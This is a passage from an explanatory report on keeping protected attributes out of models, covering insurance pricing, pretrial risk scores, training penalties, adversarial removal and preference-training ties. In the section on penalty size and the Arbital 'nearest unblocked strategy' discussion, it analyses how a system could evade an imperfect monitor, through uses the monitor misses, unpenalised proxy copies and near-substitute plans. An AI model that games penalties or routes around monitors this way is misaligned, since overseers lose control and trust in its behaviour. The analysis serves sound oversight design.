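A customer with x = 1 costs 20 more than a customer with x = 0 and the same d, but the insurer that deletes d charges the first customer 80 more. The other 60 is 100 × (0.8 − 0.2), the cost of d multiplied by the difference in how common d is among customers with x = 1 and x = 0. Averaging out d removes the 60 and keeps the 20.

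To use this method, the insurer trains one model on both x and d, making it as accurate as possible. When a new customer asks for a price, the insurer runs the model once for each value of d and takes the weighted average of the results, so it doesn't need to know the customer's d.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the difference with made-up figures for health insurance, in which women are 85% of smokers but 30% of non-smokers, and claim more often than men. With gender deleted, the expected number of claims is 0.229 for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker. With gender averaged out, the figures are 0.200 and 0.184, so about 70% of the apparent effect of smoking was an effect of gender. Women cause 53.6% of the costs, but would pay 47.8% of the total with gender deleted and 45.7% with it averaged out.

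Deletion is enough in two situations. If x and d are unrelated, P(d | x) is the same for everyone, so a model can't use x to infer d. If d makes no difference to claims once x is known, inferring d wouldn't help predict them. In both cases, deletion gives the same price as averaging over the actual shares.

Checking whether deletion reduces accuracy is not a reliable way to recognise these cases. In the example with 80% agreement between x and d, the squared difference between the unawareness price and the best estimate averages 1,600. With 95% agreement it would average only 475, and the two prices would be 105 and 215. Deletion would then reduce accuracy only slightly because x would have almost completely replaced d.

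### Keeping total revenue right

The insurer in the example collects an average of 160 per customer under all three pricing rules, the same as the average claim. Averaging preserves revenue here because expected claims are the sum of a part that depends on x and a part that depends on d. If P* matches the actual shares, each customer pays the part for their own x plus the average of the part for d, so the prices add up to the total cost however x and d are related.

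When x and d interact, averaging out d can make revenue differ from claims. Suppose customers with both x = 1 and d = 1 cost an extra 50. The average claim rises to 180, but averaging with equal weights gives prices of 150 and 195, which bring in only 172.5 per customer. Revenue falls short because 40% of customers have both x = 1 and d = 1, but the equal weights assume 25% do.

Lindholm and colleagues describe three ways to make up the shortfall:

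- add 7.5 to every price, giving 157.5 and 202.5;
- raise every price by the same percentage, giving about 156.5 and 203.5;
- increase the weight on d = 1 from 0.5 to 0.56, giving 156 and 204.

Where prices are too high on average, subtracting a fixed amount could make some of them negative. Changing the weights is harder to justify when the forbidden field d has more than two values, because many sets of weights may make total revenue equal total claims. Lindholm and colleagues then pick the set closest to the actual shares. In their smoking example, averaging brings in enough revenue to cover 110.77 of 112 claims, and raising the weight for women from 44.8% to 48.3% makes up the difference.

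An interaction also makes it unclear how much x should add to the price. In the modified example, x = 1 adds 20 to the claims of someone with d = 0 and 70 to those of someone with d = 1. Averaging with equal weights adds 45 to the price for everyone with x = 1. A different P* would give a different amount, but no single amount is correct for both groups.

Their larger example shows the same problem. Women aged 20 to 40 have extra childbirth costs of about 0.11 in the example's units. Because women make up 45% of the customers, averaging adds about 0.05 to the price for everyone aged 20 to 40. Age remains a permitted factor, so men in that age group pay part of a cost that only women have.

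Some interactions are impossible to estimate. Suppose an insurer records education and some customers attended a girls' college. No men attended one, so the insurer cannot estimate from its data what a man with that education would cost. It could give all the weight in the average to women, but this fails if other customers attended a boys' college. Lindholm and colleagues suggest either dropping the education column or assuming that gender has the same effect at every college, an assumption nobody could check.

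### When averaging widens the gap

Averaging does not always move prices in the protected group's favour. Suppose the proportions in the first example were reversed, so that 20% of customers with x = 1 and 80% of those with x = 0 had d = 1. Deleting d would give prices of 180 for x = 0 and 140 for x = 1, as if x = 1 made people cheaper to insure. Averaging would again give 150 and 170, which reflects the true effect of x, an increase of 20.

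Whether this is an improvement depends on why x predicts claims. Lindholm and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the discrimination-free price equals the claims we would expect if someone set x to a given value without changing d. In their basic version, d can affect both x and claims, and x can affect claims, but no unobserved factor can affect both x and claims. They emphasise that the formula can be calculated without these assumptions, but the result then has no causal meaning.

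Kusner and colleagues' red-car example violates the last assumption, because aggressiveness affects both the choice of car and the accident rate. If race is deleted, members of the group that likes red cars pay 0.8 more than equally aggressive drivers outside it. The best-estimate price is X − A, where X is the preference for red and A is race. Averaging over race gives X − 0.5, so members of the group pay 1.0 more. The disparity is larger than with deletion because averaging keeps the full weight on the preference for red, which was correct only when race was also subtracted.

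A designer considering averaging therefore has to ask whether the permitted columns affect the outcome or merely reveal something else that does. The answer is fairly clear for smoking, but it may not be for the colour of a car or for many of the columns in a large commercial dataset.

### Risk scores in New York

The economists Pope and Sydnor introduced the procedure in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). They wanted to eliminate proxy effects from models that use contentious variables, such as postcodes and credit scores, while losing less accuracy than they would by banning those variables. Lindholm and colleagues say the procedure is essentially the same as their own, to which they add a definition in terms of probability and the corrections to revenue.

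Yang and Dobbie applied this method to pretrial release decisions. They first fitted a model with race as an input, so that the other inputs did not take on race's predictive power. To score a defendant, they replaced race with its average value in the population. In a linear model this gives the same result as averaging the predictions, but in most other models it does not, so it is safer to run the model for each value of d and average the predictions, as the insurer did.

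Yang and Dobbie's data covered 264,379 cases from New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. All of the defendants were Black or white men whom judges had released. The models predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, using age, current charges, criminal record, past failures to appear and average income in the county of arrest. Yang and Dobbie chose these inputs to resemble those of the PSA, a widely used risk tool from Arnold Ventures.

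Every input was statistically associated with race, so banning all such inputs would have left nothing to predict from. The proxy effects on individual inputs were modest. Being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.8 percentage points without race in the model, compared with 2.6 with race included. A drunk driving charge lowered it by 7.2 points without race and 6.4 with it. White defendants were older on average and three times as likely to face that charge, so these inputs absorbed some of the predictive power of race when it was left out.

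Yang and Dobbie also tested a model trained only on white defendants and then used for everyone. In the notation above, this gives white defendants all the weight in P*. They simulated what would happen if a court used each model to release the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

| Model | Black share of those released | Released defendants who fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
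| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Black men made up 76% of the defendants in the data. Yang and Dobbie estimated that if the court had used averaging instead of deletion, it would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants across the city over the period, with 76 more failures to appear. Because the total number released stays the same, the court would also have detained about 3,500 more white defendants.

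Most of the reduction in Black defendants detained, which Yang and Dobbie describe as substantial, came from deleting race. Deletion raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 percentage points, and averaging raised it by another 0.9. If the court released 90% of defendants, averaging would add only 0.05 points. These models used few inputs and explained less than 5% of the variation in failures to appear, so they could reconstruct race only to a limited extent. Averaging might make more difference in a model with hundreds of columns, but the New York results don't show this.

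The data also omit defendants whom judges detained. The inputs may relate differently to failure to appear among these defendants, which would make the simulated effects of releasing more people inaccurate.

The model trained on white defendants shows how much interactions can matter. Being ten years older lowered a defendant's predicted risk by only 1.2 points. A property charge raised predicted risk by 2.6 points, but lowered it by 1.3 points in the model trained on everyone. When the simulated court released 70% of defendants, the model trained on white defendants selected a slightly smaller share of Black defendants than simple deletion did.

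Yang and Dobbie train on white defendants because biased policing may have distorted the records of Black defendants, which would make those records a less reliable guide to risk. But the finished model still takes a Black defendant's own record as input, so any arrests in it that a white person would have escaped can still raise the score.

### Equal treatment and unequal outcomes

Averaging gives people with the same permitted characteristics the same price, but different groups can still pay different prices on average. In the first example, 80% of customers with d = 1 also have x = 1. After averaging, customers with d = 1 pay 166 on average, while those with d = 0 pay 154. The difference of 12 comes entirely from the real cost of x.

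Lindholm and colleagues, writing on fairness in insurance, show that even an uncontroversial price can fail three common tests of equality between groups. Their example is the insurer described earlier, whose price fails independence even though knowing the protected trait would not improve its predictions. The price also fails equalised odds, which requires the price to be independent of the trait among customers with the same claims, and predictive parity, which requires claims to be independent of the trait among customers who pay the same price.

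The last failure occurs because another permitted factor affects how much a customer's claims vary but not their average. That factor is strongly correlated with the trait, so among people who pay the same price, the trait still helps predict how much their claims vary. Whether an insurer should remove such differences is a legal and ethical question. Lindholm and colleagues do not claim that their formula matches any country's legal definition of discrimination.

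Averaging also fails to end proxy use as Datta and colleagues define it. In the first example, x has an association with d of about 0.16 on their scale. Replacing a customer's x with that of a random customer changes the price half the time, so x has an influence of 0.5. Both figures are the same whether the insurer deletes d or averages it out, because influence is measured by how often the output changes, not by how much. An auditor who set the thresholds for association and influence at 0.1 would flag both pricing rules, even though one charges 80 for x and the other 20. The auditor would then have to judge whether the remaining use of x is acceptable.

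Averaging out d is also less accurate than deleting it. In the example, the squared difference from the best-estimate price averages 1,600 with d deleted and 2,500 with d averaged out. Banning x as well and charging everyone 160 would raise it to 3,200, which fits Pope and Sydnor's case for keeping contentious variables and correcting for their proxy effects. But averaging isn't always more accurate than charging everyone the same price. If x and d had the reversed relation described above, averaging would still give 2,500, while a single price would give only 2,000.

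When an insurer's prices are less accurate, some customers pay more of other customers' costs. In the first example, customers with d = 0 cost 104 on average, but they pay 136 if the insurer deletes d and 154 if it averages d out. Some may respond by buying less insurance, which would leave the insurer with a costlier mix of customers and force it to raise prices. Actuaries call this adverse selection. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge the risk but do not estimate its size.

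### Making the price insensitive

Another approach is to measure how the price would respond to a small change in the protected attribute. *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) applies this to prices that include a margin for risk as well as the expected claims. For example, an insurer might charge the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes.

They imagine stretching the protected attribute by a small proportion, from D to D(1 + ε), and measure how fast the price changes. Write g(x, d) for claims as a function of the characteristics, apart from random error. The sensitivity for customers with characteristics x is

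E[D · ∂g/∂d · γ(U) | X = x].

U is an outcome's rank among all possible outcomes for such a customer, from 0 for the cheapest to 1 for the most expensive, and γ(U) is the weight the pricing rule gives that rank. For the insurer that charges for the worst tenth of outcomes, γ is 10 in that tenth and 0 elsewhere.

Miao and Pesenti then bring this sensitivity to zero by changing the probabilities of the possible outcomes as little as possible. They do not change the pricing rule. They also require the expected claims for each set of permitted characteristics to stay the same, so that the insurer covers its costs and no group of customers subsidises another.

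That requirement limits what the method can remove. If an insurer charges exactly the expected claims, its price is Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x), the unawareness price, which includes the effect of whatever can be inferred about d from x. The method can therefore change the margin for risk but not the inference that averaging was designed to remove. It suits a regulator worried mainly about cross-subsidies better than one worried about proxies.

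The method is also less natural for attributes such as sex, which have categories instead of amounts. Miao and Pesenti handle these by giving each category a number and replacing it with a narrow cluster of values around that number. With several protected attributes, there may be no single adjustment that removes sensitivity to all of them. In that case, they calculate one adjustment for each attribute and combine them into a compromise, which remains somewhat sensitive to at least one attribute.

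### Holding sensitive data in order not to use it

All of these alternatives to deletion need data on the protected attribute, at least during training. An insurer that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity can't estimate μ(x, d), so it can't average ethnicity out. If it records sex but not ethnicity, it can average out only sex, and its prices may still depend on inferred ethnicity.

Prince and Schwarcz therefore suggest that lawmakers could require firms to collect and disclose data on people's membership in protected groups, and to use models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables. In the United States, many lawyers think any use of race in an algorithm probably violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Yang and Dobbie reply that race should be allowed in training if it is used to keep race out of individual predictions. They knew of no court system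 that used either of their methods, and thought lawyers' objection to using race was probably the reason.

An insurer may not need to know the attribute for every customer. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that takes only permitted characteristics as input and produces a separate price for each value of d. The insurer then averages these prices as before. Where a customer's d is missing from the training data, the network predicts it. On synthetic data with many missing values, this was much more accurate than training an ordinary network on the complete records alone. But the insurer is then training a model to infer the protected attribute, so it has to make sure that nobody uses those predictions for anything else.

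Another option is to use sensitive data that has been deliberately randomised. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes a method in which a trusted third party holds only a randomised version of each person's sensitive attribute. The insurer sends the third party permitted characteristics and claims, and may first transform the characteristics to hide their meaning. The third party trains a separate pricing function for each group, then returns the functions and the averaged prices to the insurer, which never sees anyone's attribute.

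A calculation with the first example shows how random answers can be enough. Suppose each recorded d is correct with probability 0.8, and the errors have nothing to do with claims. Among customers with x = 1, 68% will have a recorded value of 1, and their claims will average about 214. The claims of the other 32% will average 170. Knowing the error rate, the third party can work out that 94% of the first set and 50% of the second really have d = 1. The two averages then give two equations:

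0.94a + 0.06b = 214 and 0.5a + 0.5b = 170,

where a and b are the expected claims for d = 1 and d = 0. Their solution is a = 220 and b = 120 apart from rounding, the correct best-estimate prices. The third party has recovered them without being certain of any individual's attribute.

The result depends on knowing the error rate. If the third party believed that 90% of the recorded values were correct, the same method would give averaged prices of about 134 and 186. The gap would be 53 instead of 20, so more than half of the inferred effect of d would remain. Zhang and colleagues also develop a method for unknown error rates and study how a wrong rate affects prices. Random errors also make estimates less precise, so the method needs more data than one that uses the true attributes.

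European law now lets more organisations hold the real data for this purpose. EU data-protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions and health. The AI Act of 2024 made an exception for companies that provide high-risk AI systems and need such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Its stated reason is that harmful bias can also arise in those cases, for example when an authority uses a scoring tool to decide who gets a licence. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

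The exception in the new Article 4a (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*) allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data only "exceptionally" and as far as is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Providers must also show that other data, including synthetic data, would not do this effectively. Better methods for working with substitutes could therefore make the exception harder to rely on. If an insurer could remove the effect of ethnicity using randomised records, a regulator might ask why it needed the real ones.

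The National Law Review reported that before the amendment passed, the EU's data-protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the strict-necessity test, define the scope clearly and require robust safeguards. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards for this kind of data. The regulation's preamble states that the old limits and safeguards still apply. The clearest change is that more organisations may now hold the data, and each could misuse or lose it.

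## Writing the prohibition into the training objective

An insurer can delete a field from the data or average out its effect when using the finished model. A designer can also penalize the model during training for using forbidden data. This requires a measure of how much the model uses that data, written U(θ) below. As before, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and L(θ) for its average error.

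### Penalties and constraints

With a penalty, training makes the sum of error and measured use as small as possible:

minimise L(θ) + λ·U(θ).

The number λ sets how much error the designer will accept to avoid one unit of use. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit c instead:

minimise L(θ) subject to U(θ) ≤ c.

The insurer that deleted d charged 120 to customers with x = 0 and 200 to those with x = 1. Customers with d = 1 paid 48 more on average than customers with d = 0. If the insurer measures use by this gap and error by the average squared difference between prices and claims, a penalty of λ reduces the gap to 48 − 0.72λ, until it reaches zero. The gap is 33.6 with λ = 20 and 12 with λ = 50. The prices at λ = 50 are 150 and 170, the same as when the insurer averages out d.

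The insurer could not have guessed that 50 was the right penalty. The right penalty also depends on the data. If the effect of d on claims doubled from 100 to 200, a penalty of 50 would leave a gap of 48.

To train with a constraint, a designer can adjust λ along the way. After each round of training, the designer measures the use and sets

new λ = λ + η·(U(θ) − c),

or zero if this is negative, where η is a step size. The penalty rises while use is above the limit and falls while it is below. With a limit of 12 and a step size of 1, the insurer's λ goes from 0 to 36, 46 and 49, and settles at 50. The gap falls from 48 to 22, 15 and 13, and settles at 12. If the effect of d doubled, the same procedure would raise λ to 100 and bring the gap back to 12.

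A penalty allows the model to use the prohibited data whenever this reduces error by more than the penalty it adds, while a constraint holds measured use to the limit however much accuracy is lost. In a large neural network, though, λ, the multiplier that enforces the constraint, may not settle on a value, and the designer may have to stop training while the model is still over the limit.

### What each measure leaves out

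One way to measure use is to flip the attribute, leave every other input alone, and see how much the output changes. This detects only explicit use. In the red-car example, the insurer that prices by colour alone scores 0, and the one that uses race to correct for colour scores 1. Penalising this measure would therefore push the insurer towards pricing by colour alone, which makes prices depend on race indirectly. The counterfactual test avoids this problem, but it requires a causal model.

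Another measure is the gap between groups' average outputs, which the insurer used above. It requires only the outputs and a record of each person's group. The gap would be zero for the retailer that hid its use of pregnancy status, because half of each group received its advertisement. The measure also counts differences that a designer may want to keep. The last 12 of the insurer's gap came entirely from the real cost of x, and a penalty above 50 would start to remove that part too.

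A designer can also train a second model, called an adversary, to predict the attribute from the first model's internal representation. The first model is then penalised more heavily when those predictions are more accurate. This can detect combinations of inputs that nobody thought to list, including the hidden step in the retailer's program. But it penalises the first model for encoding the attribute even when the output does not depend on that information, and it misses anything the adversary fails to detect.

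### Returning a model only if it passes a test

A model may meet a limit on its training data and exceed it on new data. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose algorithms that account for this. They call them Seldonian, after a fictional character. Such an algorithm has to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the training data, and a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from it. The function g measures the behaviour the user wants to limit, and is above zero when the model exceeds the limit. The user also chooses δ, the acceptable probability of failure. The algorithm works in three steps:

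1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to find a candidate model that is accurate and seems likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate a statistical upper bound on g. If the bound is at or below zero, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Suppose the limit on a gap is 0.05 and the candidate's measured gap is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.02. The 95% upper bound is about 0.03 + 1.64 × 0.02 = 0.063, which is above the limit, so the algorithm returns no model. With four times as much test data and the same measured gap, the standard error would halve, the bound would be about 0.046, and the algorithm would return the model.

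Thomas and colleagues tested the method on records of 43,303 students in Brazil, using nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's grade average in the first three semesters of university. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) all tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%.

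In another experiment, algorithms predicted whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithm stayed within the unfairness limit in every trial. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each exceeded it under at least one definition.

These limits restrict a model's errors and outcomes, but not which information it uses. A model could equalise its average errors by inferring each student's sex from the exam scores and adding a correction for women. It would pass the test, because the user asked for equal errors.

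Another of their experiments compares a penalty with a tested limit. A program learned how much insulin a simulated diabetes patient should inject before meals. One version's objective penalised low blood sugar, yet it often returned a treatment that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian version was otherwise very similar, but it never returned such a treatment in 200 trials. It could improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data.

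Thomas and colleagues say their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the data, because the only randomness in the formula is in which data the algorithm received.

### How large a penalty has to be

If a monitor detects forbidden use only some of the time, the penalty for each detected case has to make up for the cases it misses. Suppose a system earns 1 for each correct answer, and forbidden data raises its expected score by g per decision. A monitor catches the use with probability q and charges the system an amount c. Using the data then changes the expected score by

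g − q·c,

which is negative only if c > g/q.

In the coin example, the forbidden cue raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, so g is 0.10. If the monitor catches a quarter of the uses, the penalty has to exceed 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. With a penalty of 0.30, the system would still gain 0.025 per decision by using the cue.

False alarms raise the penalty needed to discourage forbidden use. If the monitor also flags a share f of the decisions that involve no forbidden use, only the difference between the two flagging rates discourages it, so the penalty must exceed g/(q − f). With 5% false alarms, this threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and a system that follows the rule loses an average of 0.025 per decision to mistaken penalties. If the monitor flags permitted and forbidden decisions equally often, no penalty is large enough to discourage forbidden use.

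An average gain can be misleading too, because a system may use the forbidden data only where it helps most. Suppose the data adds 0.02 on the easy 80% of cases and 0.42 on the hard 20%. The average gain is still 0.10, but a penalty of 0.40 applied with probability 0.25 stops the use only on easy cases. The expected penalty is 0.10, so the system still gains 0.32 on hard cases. Stopping the use there takes a penalty above 0.42/0.25 = 1.68.

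The detection rate may also fall during training, because the objective favours uses of the cue that the monitor tends to miss. If the system finds a way to use the cue that the monitor detects only 5% of the time, a penalty of 0.40 averages 0.02 per decision, and the threshold rises to 2.

No penalty on a forbidden cue, however large, will stop the system from using an unpenalized copy of it. Suppose the data includes a copy that matches the cue 95% of the time, and the monitor checks only for the original. The system can switch to the copy, which gives it 86% accuracy and a gain of 0.06 per decision with no penalty. Raising the penalty on the original from 0.40 to 40 would not change this. The designer would also have to penalize use of the copy, by more than 0.24 if the monitor caught it as often as it catches use of the original.

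### When a blocked strategy has a close substitute

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that this kind of switching is a general problem with penalties. If a penalty rules out the best strategy, the next best may be a very similar one that barely avoids the penalty.

In the article's main example, programmers give an AI system the goal of making people happy. Once the system is capable enough, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. Its best remaining plan is to use cocaine. When the programmers penalise every listed drug, its best plan is to develop a new one. After further penalties, it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily. Each penalty works until the system can consider more options.

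Arbital gives three conditions for the problem to occur:

- the system searches for whatever best achieves its goal;
- there are too many similar strategies for anyone to describe them all;
- the designers cannot specify exactly what they value.

In noughts and crosses, a designer can safely forbid the centre square because they can check that no other square serves the same purpose. In complicated settings, the article recommends allowing only approved strategies instead of allowing everything except a list of forbidden ones.

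The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that he largely agreed, but doubted that anyone would build a system this way. He thought a system that maximises a goal minus improvised penalties "looks totally doomed" for many reasons, so he expected sensible researchers to work on other designs. The reply was that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a wide range of options, even if their designers had meant them to seek human approval.

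Christiano's objection has less force for ordinary prediction, where a common proposal is to penalize the use of a named attribute. A model trained to reduce its error gains from a substitute for that attribute only if the substitute improves accuracy. In the coin example, when the only copy of the forbidden cue is 80% faithful, the copy does not improve accuracy, so a large enough penalty on the original cue ends the forbidden use. A designer can check for substitutes by training one model without the named cue and another on approved inputs only. If the first is clearly more accurate, some of the unapproved inputs still improve prediction, and the designer has to find out whether they are proxies for the cue.

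Approving inputs one at a time does not solve the problem either, because approved columns can together act as a proxy for the forbidden information. The main reason to use an adversary is that it penalises that information whatever combination of inputs it comes from.

### Training against an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how well an adversary hides a writer's race, gender and age. They trained networks on Twitter messages from which they had removed emojis and mentions of other users. Each network predicted either whether a message was positive or negative, judged by its original emojis, or whether it had mentioned another user.

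Each network had an encoder h, which turned a message x into a list of numbers, and a classifier c, which used those numbers to predict the label y. An adversary tried to predict the hidden attribute z from the same numbers. It trained to reduce its own error, while the encoder and classifier trained to minimise

error of c(h(x)) on y − λ · error of the adversary on z.

The minus sign rewards the encoder for making the adversary fail. The data contained equal numbers from each of the two groups, so random guessing would be right half the time.

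The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design, the attacker, to predict race from the encoder's output. The attacker was right 56.0% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the adversary on the same messages. On 166,000 messages not used in training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

| Task and hidden attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy, with adversary |
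|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of the information about gender. In every case the adversary's accuracy during training was around 50%, so the penalty indicated that almost none of this information remained.

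Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary. In the sentiment task, raising λ, the weight on the adversary's error, from 1 to 3 increased the attacker's accuracy to 60.2%, and at 5 the network failed to learn the task. Once an adversary is guessing at random, it gives the encoder little indication of what to remove, so giving its error more weight need not help. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the main task. Larger adversaries helped with gender and age, but no setting worked best in every case.

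An attacker could recover the attributes even from the training messages, so the encoder had not merely memorised how to fool the adversary on them. The messages from which attackers consistently identified the writer's race contained rarer words than the others. The encoder may have seen such words too few times to learn to hide what they reveal. Another possible cause is that the adversary was trained against an encoder that kept changing, whereas the attacker was trained against a fixed one.

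These figures measure whether information about race was encoded, not whether the sentiment classifier used it. The race labels were estimates based partly on the words in the messages, which made race unusually easy to predict. Still, the figures show that a penalty can reach its minimum while the forbidden information remains. Elazar and Goldberg advise designers to check the result with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data, rather than trust the adversary's score.

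### Adding pairs of equal value

A recent method discourages forbidden use without adding a term to the loss function. It applies to preference training, which developers use to make language models more helpful. For each prompt, someone marks the better of two responses, and training makes the model favour responses like the winner. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is how much more the model favours the winner than the loser. If winners tend to be longer or more flattering, the model may learn to favour length or flattery.

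Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studied when this happens. They divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which do not. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- the model scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features;
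- the margins m stay well below 1 in size, so the loss is almost quadratic;
- no feature difference is an exact combination of the others.

Training on unlimited data then changes the weights by an amount w that satisfies

Σw = (2/β)·μ.

Here μ is the average difference in features between winner and loser, Σ is a table of the average product of each pair of feature differences, and β is a constant that scales the margins. By the theorem, the spurious features "generically" get some weight if they differ on average between winners and losers, or if their differences are correlated with those of the causal features. More data from the same source only improves the estimates of μ and Σ, so it does not remove this weight. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) separately argues that DPO increases the weight on a spurious feature that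 is more strongly associated with winners than with losers.

A model can learn the wrong feature from people's choices. For example, suppose people choose the better of two responses 55% of the time, whether its quality is higher by 1 unit or by 3, and the better response is always 1 unit longer. With β = 1, the ideal margin in favour of the better response is about 0.2 for every pair. The length difference is also the same for every pair, so a weight of about 0.2 on length and none on quality fits the choices perfectly.

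The word "generically" excludes cases where the effects on a spurious weight cancel exactly. One important case is when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, with quality as the only influence. Suppose people instead choose the better response 55% of the time when it is better by 1 unit and about 65% when it is better by 3. The ideal margin is then proportional to the difference in quality, so a weight of 0.2 on quality fits perfectly and length gets no weight, although the better response is still always longer. Real choices will rarely follow the model exactly, but the closer they come, the smaller the spurious weight can be. The theorem establishes that the weight is usually not zero but does not show that it is large.

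To reduce the weight, Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in their spurious features, and pick the winner of each at random. On average, a tie contributes

½·[log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)] ≈ log 2 + m²/8,

which is smallest when the model favours neither response. In the 55% example, suppose one training pair in four is a tie in which one response is 1 unit longer. The weight on length falls from 0.2 to 0.075, and the weight on quality rises from 0 to 0.05. Moya and colleagues proved that ties reduce reliance on spurious features, provided that adding them does not strengthen the remaining pull towards those features.

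Adding ties to the training data leaves the loss function unchanged but changes the objective, which is the average loss over that data. The term m²/8 works like a penalty on favouring one of two equally good responses. A designer can therefore put a prohibition into the objective by choosing the data, without measuring forbidden use, and the share of ties takes the place of λ.

After confirming the theory on linear models, Moya and colleagues tested ties on a neural network that received a scrambled mixture of causal and spurious features. They measured its accuracy on pairs where the spurious correlations were reversed. According to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, this accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs. When a quarter of the data was ties, accuracy rose to around 70% once there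 were 32,000 pairs.

They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Details such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Others, such as building age and lobby size, made no difference, but in training they had a correlation of 0.99 with quality. The table gives the model's accuracy when those correlations stayed the same, disappeared or reversed.

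| Training data | Same correlations | No correlations | Reversed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so extra data alone cannot explain why one kind helped more than the other.

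The choice of ties can greatly affect the results. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on ordinary pairs, then looked for ties where it strongly favoured one response, because a tie that the model already treats as equal has no effect on training. In another version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. In a task where safe responses usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

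A commenter on the post called weakening a correlation by changing the dataset "somewhat like cheating" and asked how it would help when people reward whatever looks good to them. The reply was that someone still has to judge which responses are equally good. If careful reviewers do this, ties can make a model rely less on what looks good at a glance, but they can't correct the reviewers' mistakes.

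Ties have an advantage over penalties on named cues, because the responses in a varied collection of ties will differ in features that nobody has listed. This partly answers the argument about unblocked strategies. Ties also stop having an effect once the model is indifferent between the two responses. Another option is to train on pairs where the better response is, for example, the shorter one. This works only for features the designer can name, and too many such pairs could teach the model to dislike length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a related approach of adding pairs with a stylistic bias chosen to cancel the bias in the original pairs. According to the paper, this does not remove the influence of style when style is correlated with factual content.

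All the experiments with ties used artificial tasks or artificially added cues. In the hotel task, the permitted details were enough to identify the better hotel, so the model could ignore the forbidden ones without losing accuracy. When forbidden information would improve the model's predictions, using ties to discourage its use would make the model less accurate, as a penalty would.

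## Removing information from training data and trained models

Penalizing a model for using forbidden data requires a way to measure that use, and the model may use the data in ways the measure misses. Designers can instead try to remove the information. Before training, they can alter the inputs or filter the text the model learns from. After training, they can change the model itself or edit its internal representations while it runs.

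### Altering the inputs

The cues that reveal race in a chest X-ray are spread over the whole image, so nobody can cut them out. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites research in which a model identified race from only the number of pixels at each level of brightness. One response is to distort every image, in the hope that this damages the cues to race more than the signs of disease.

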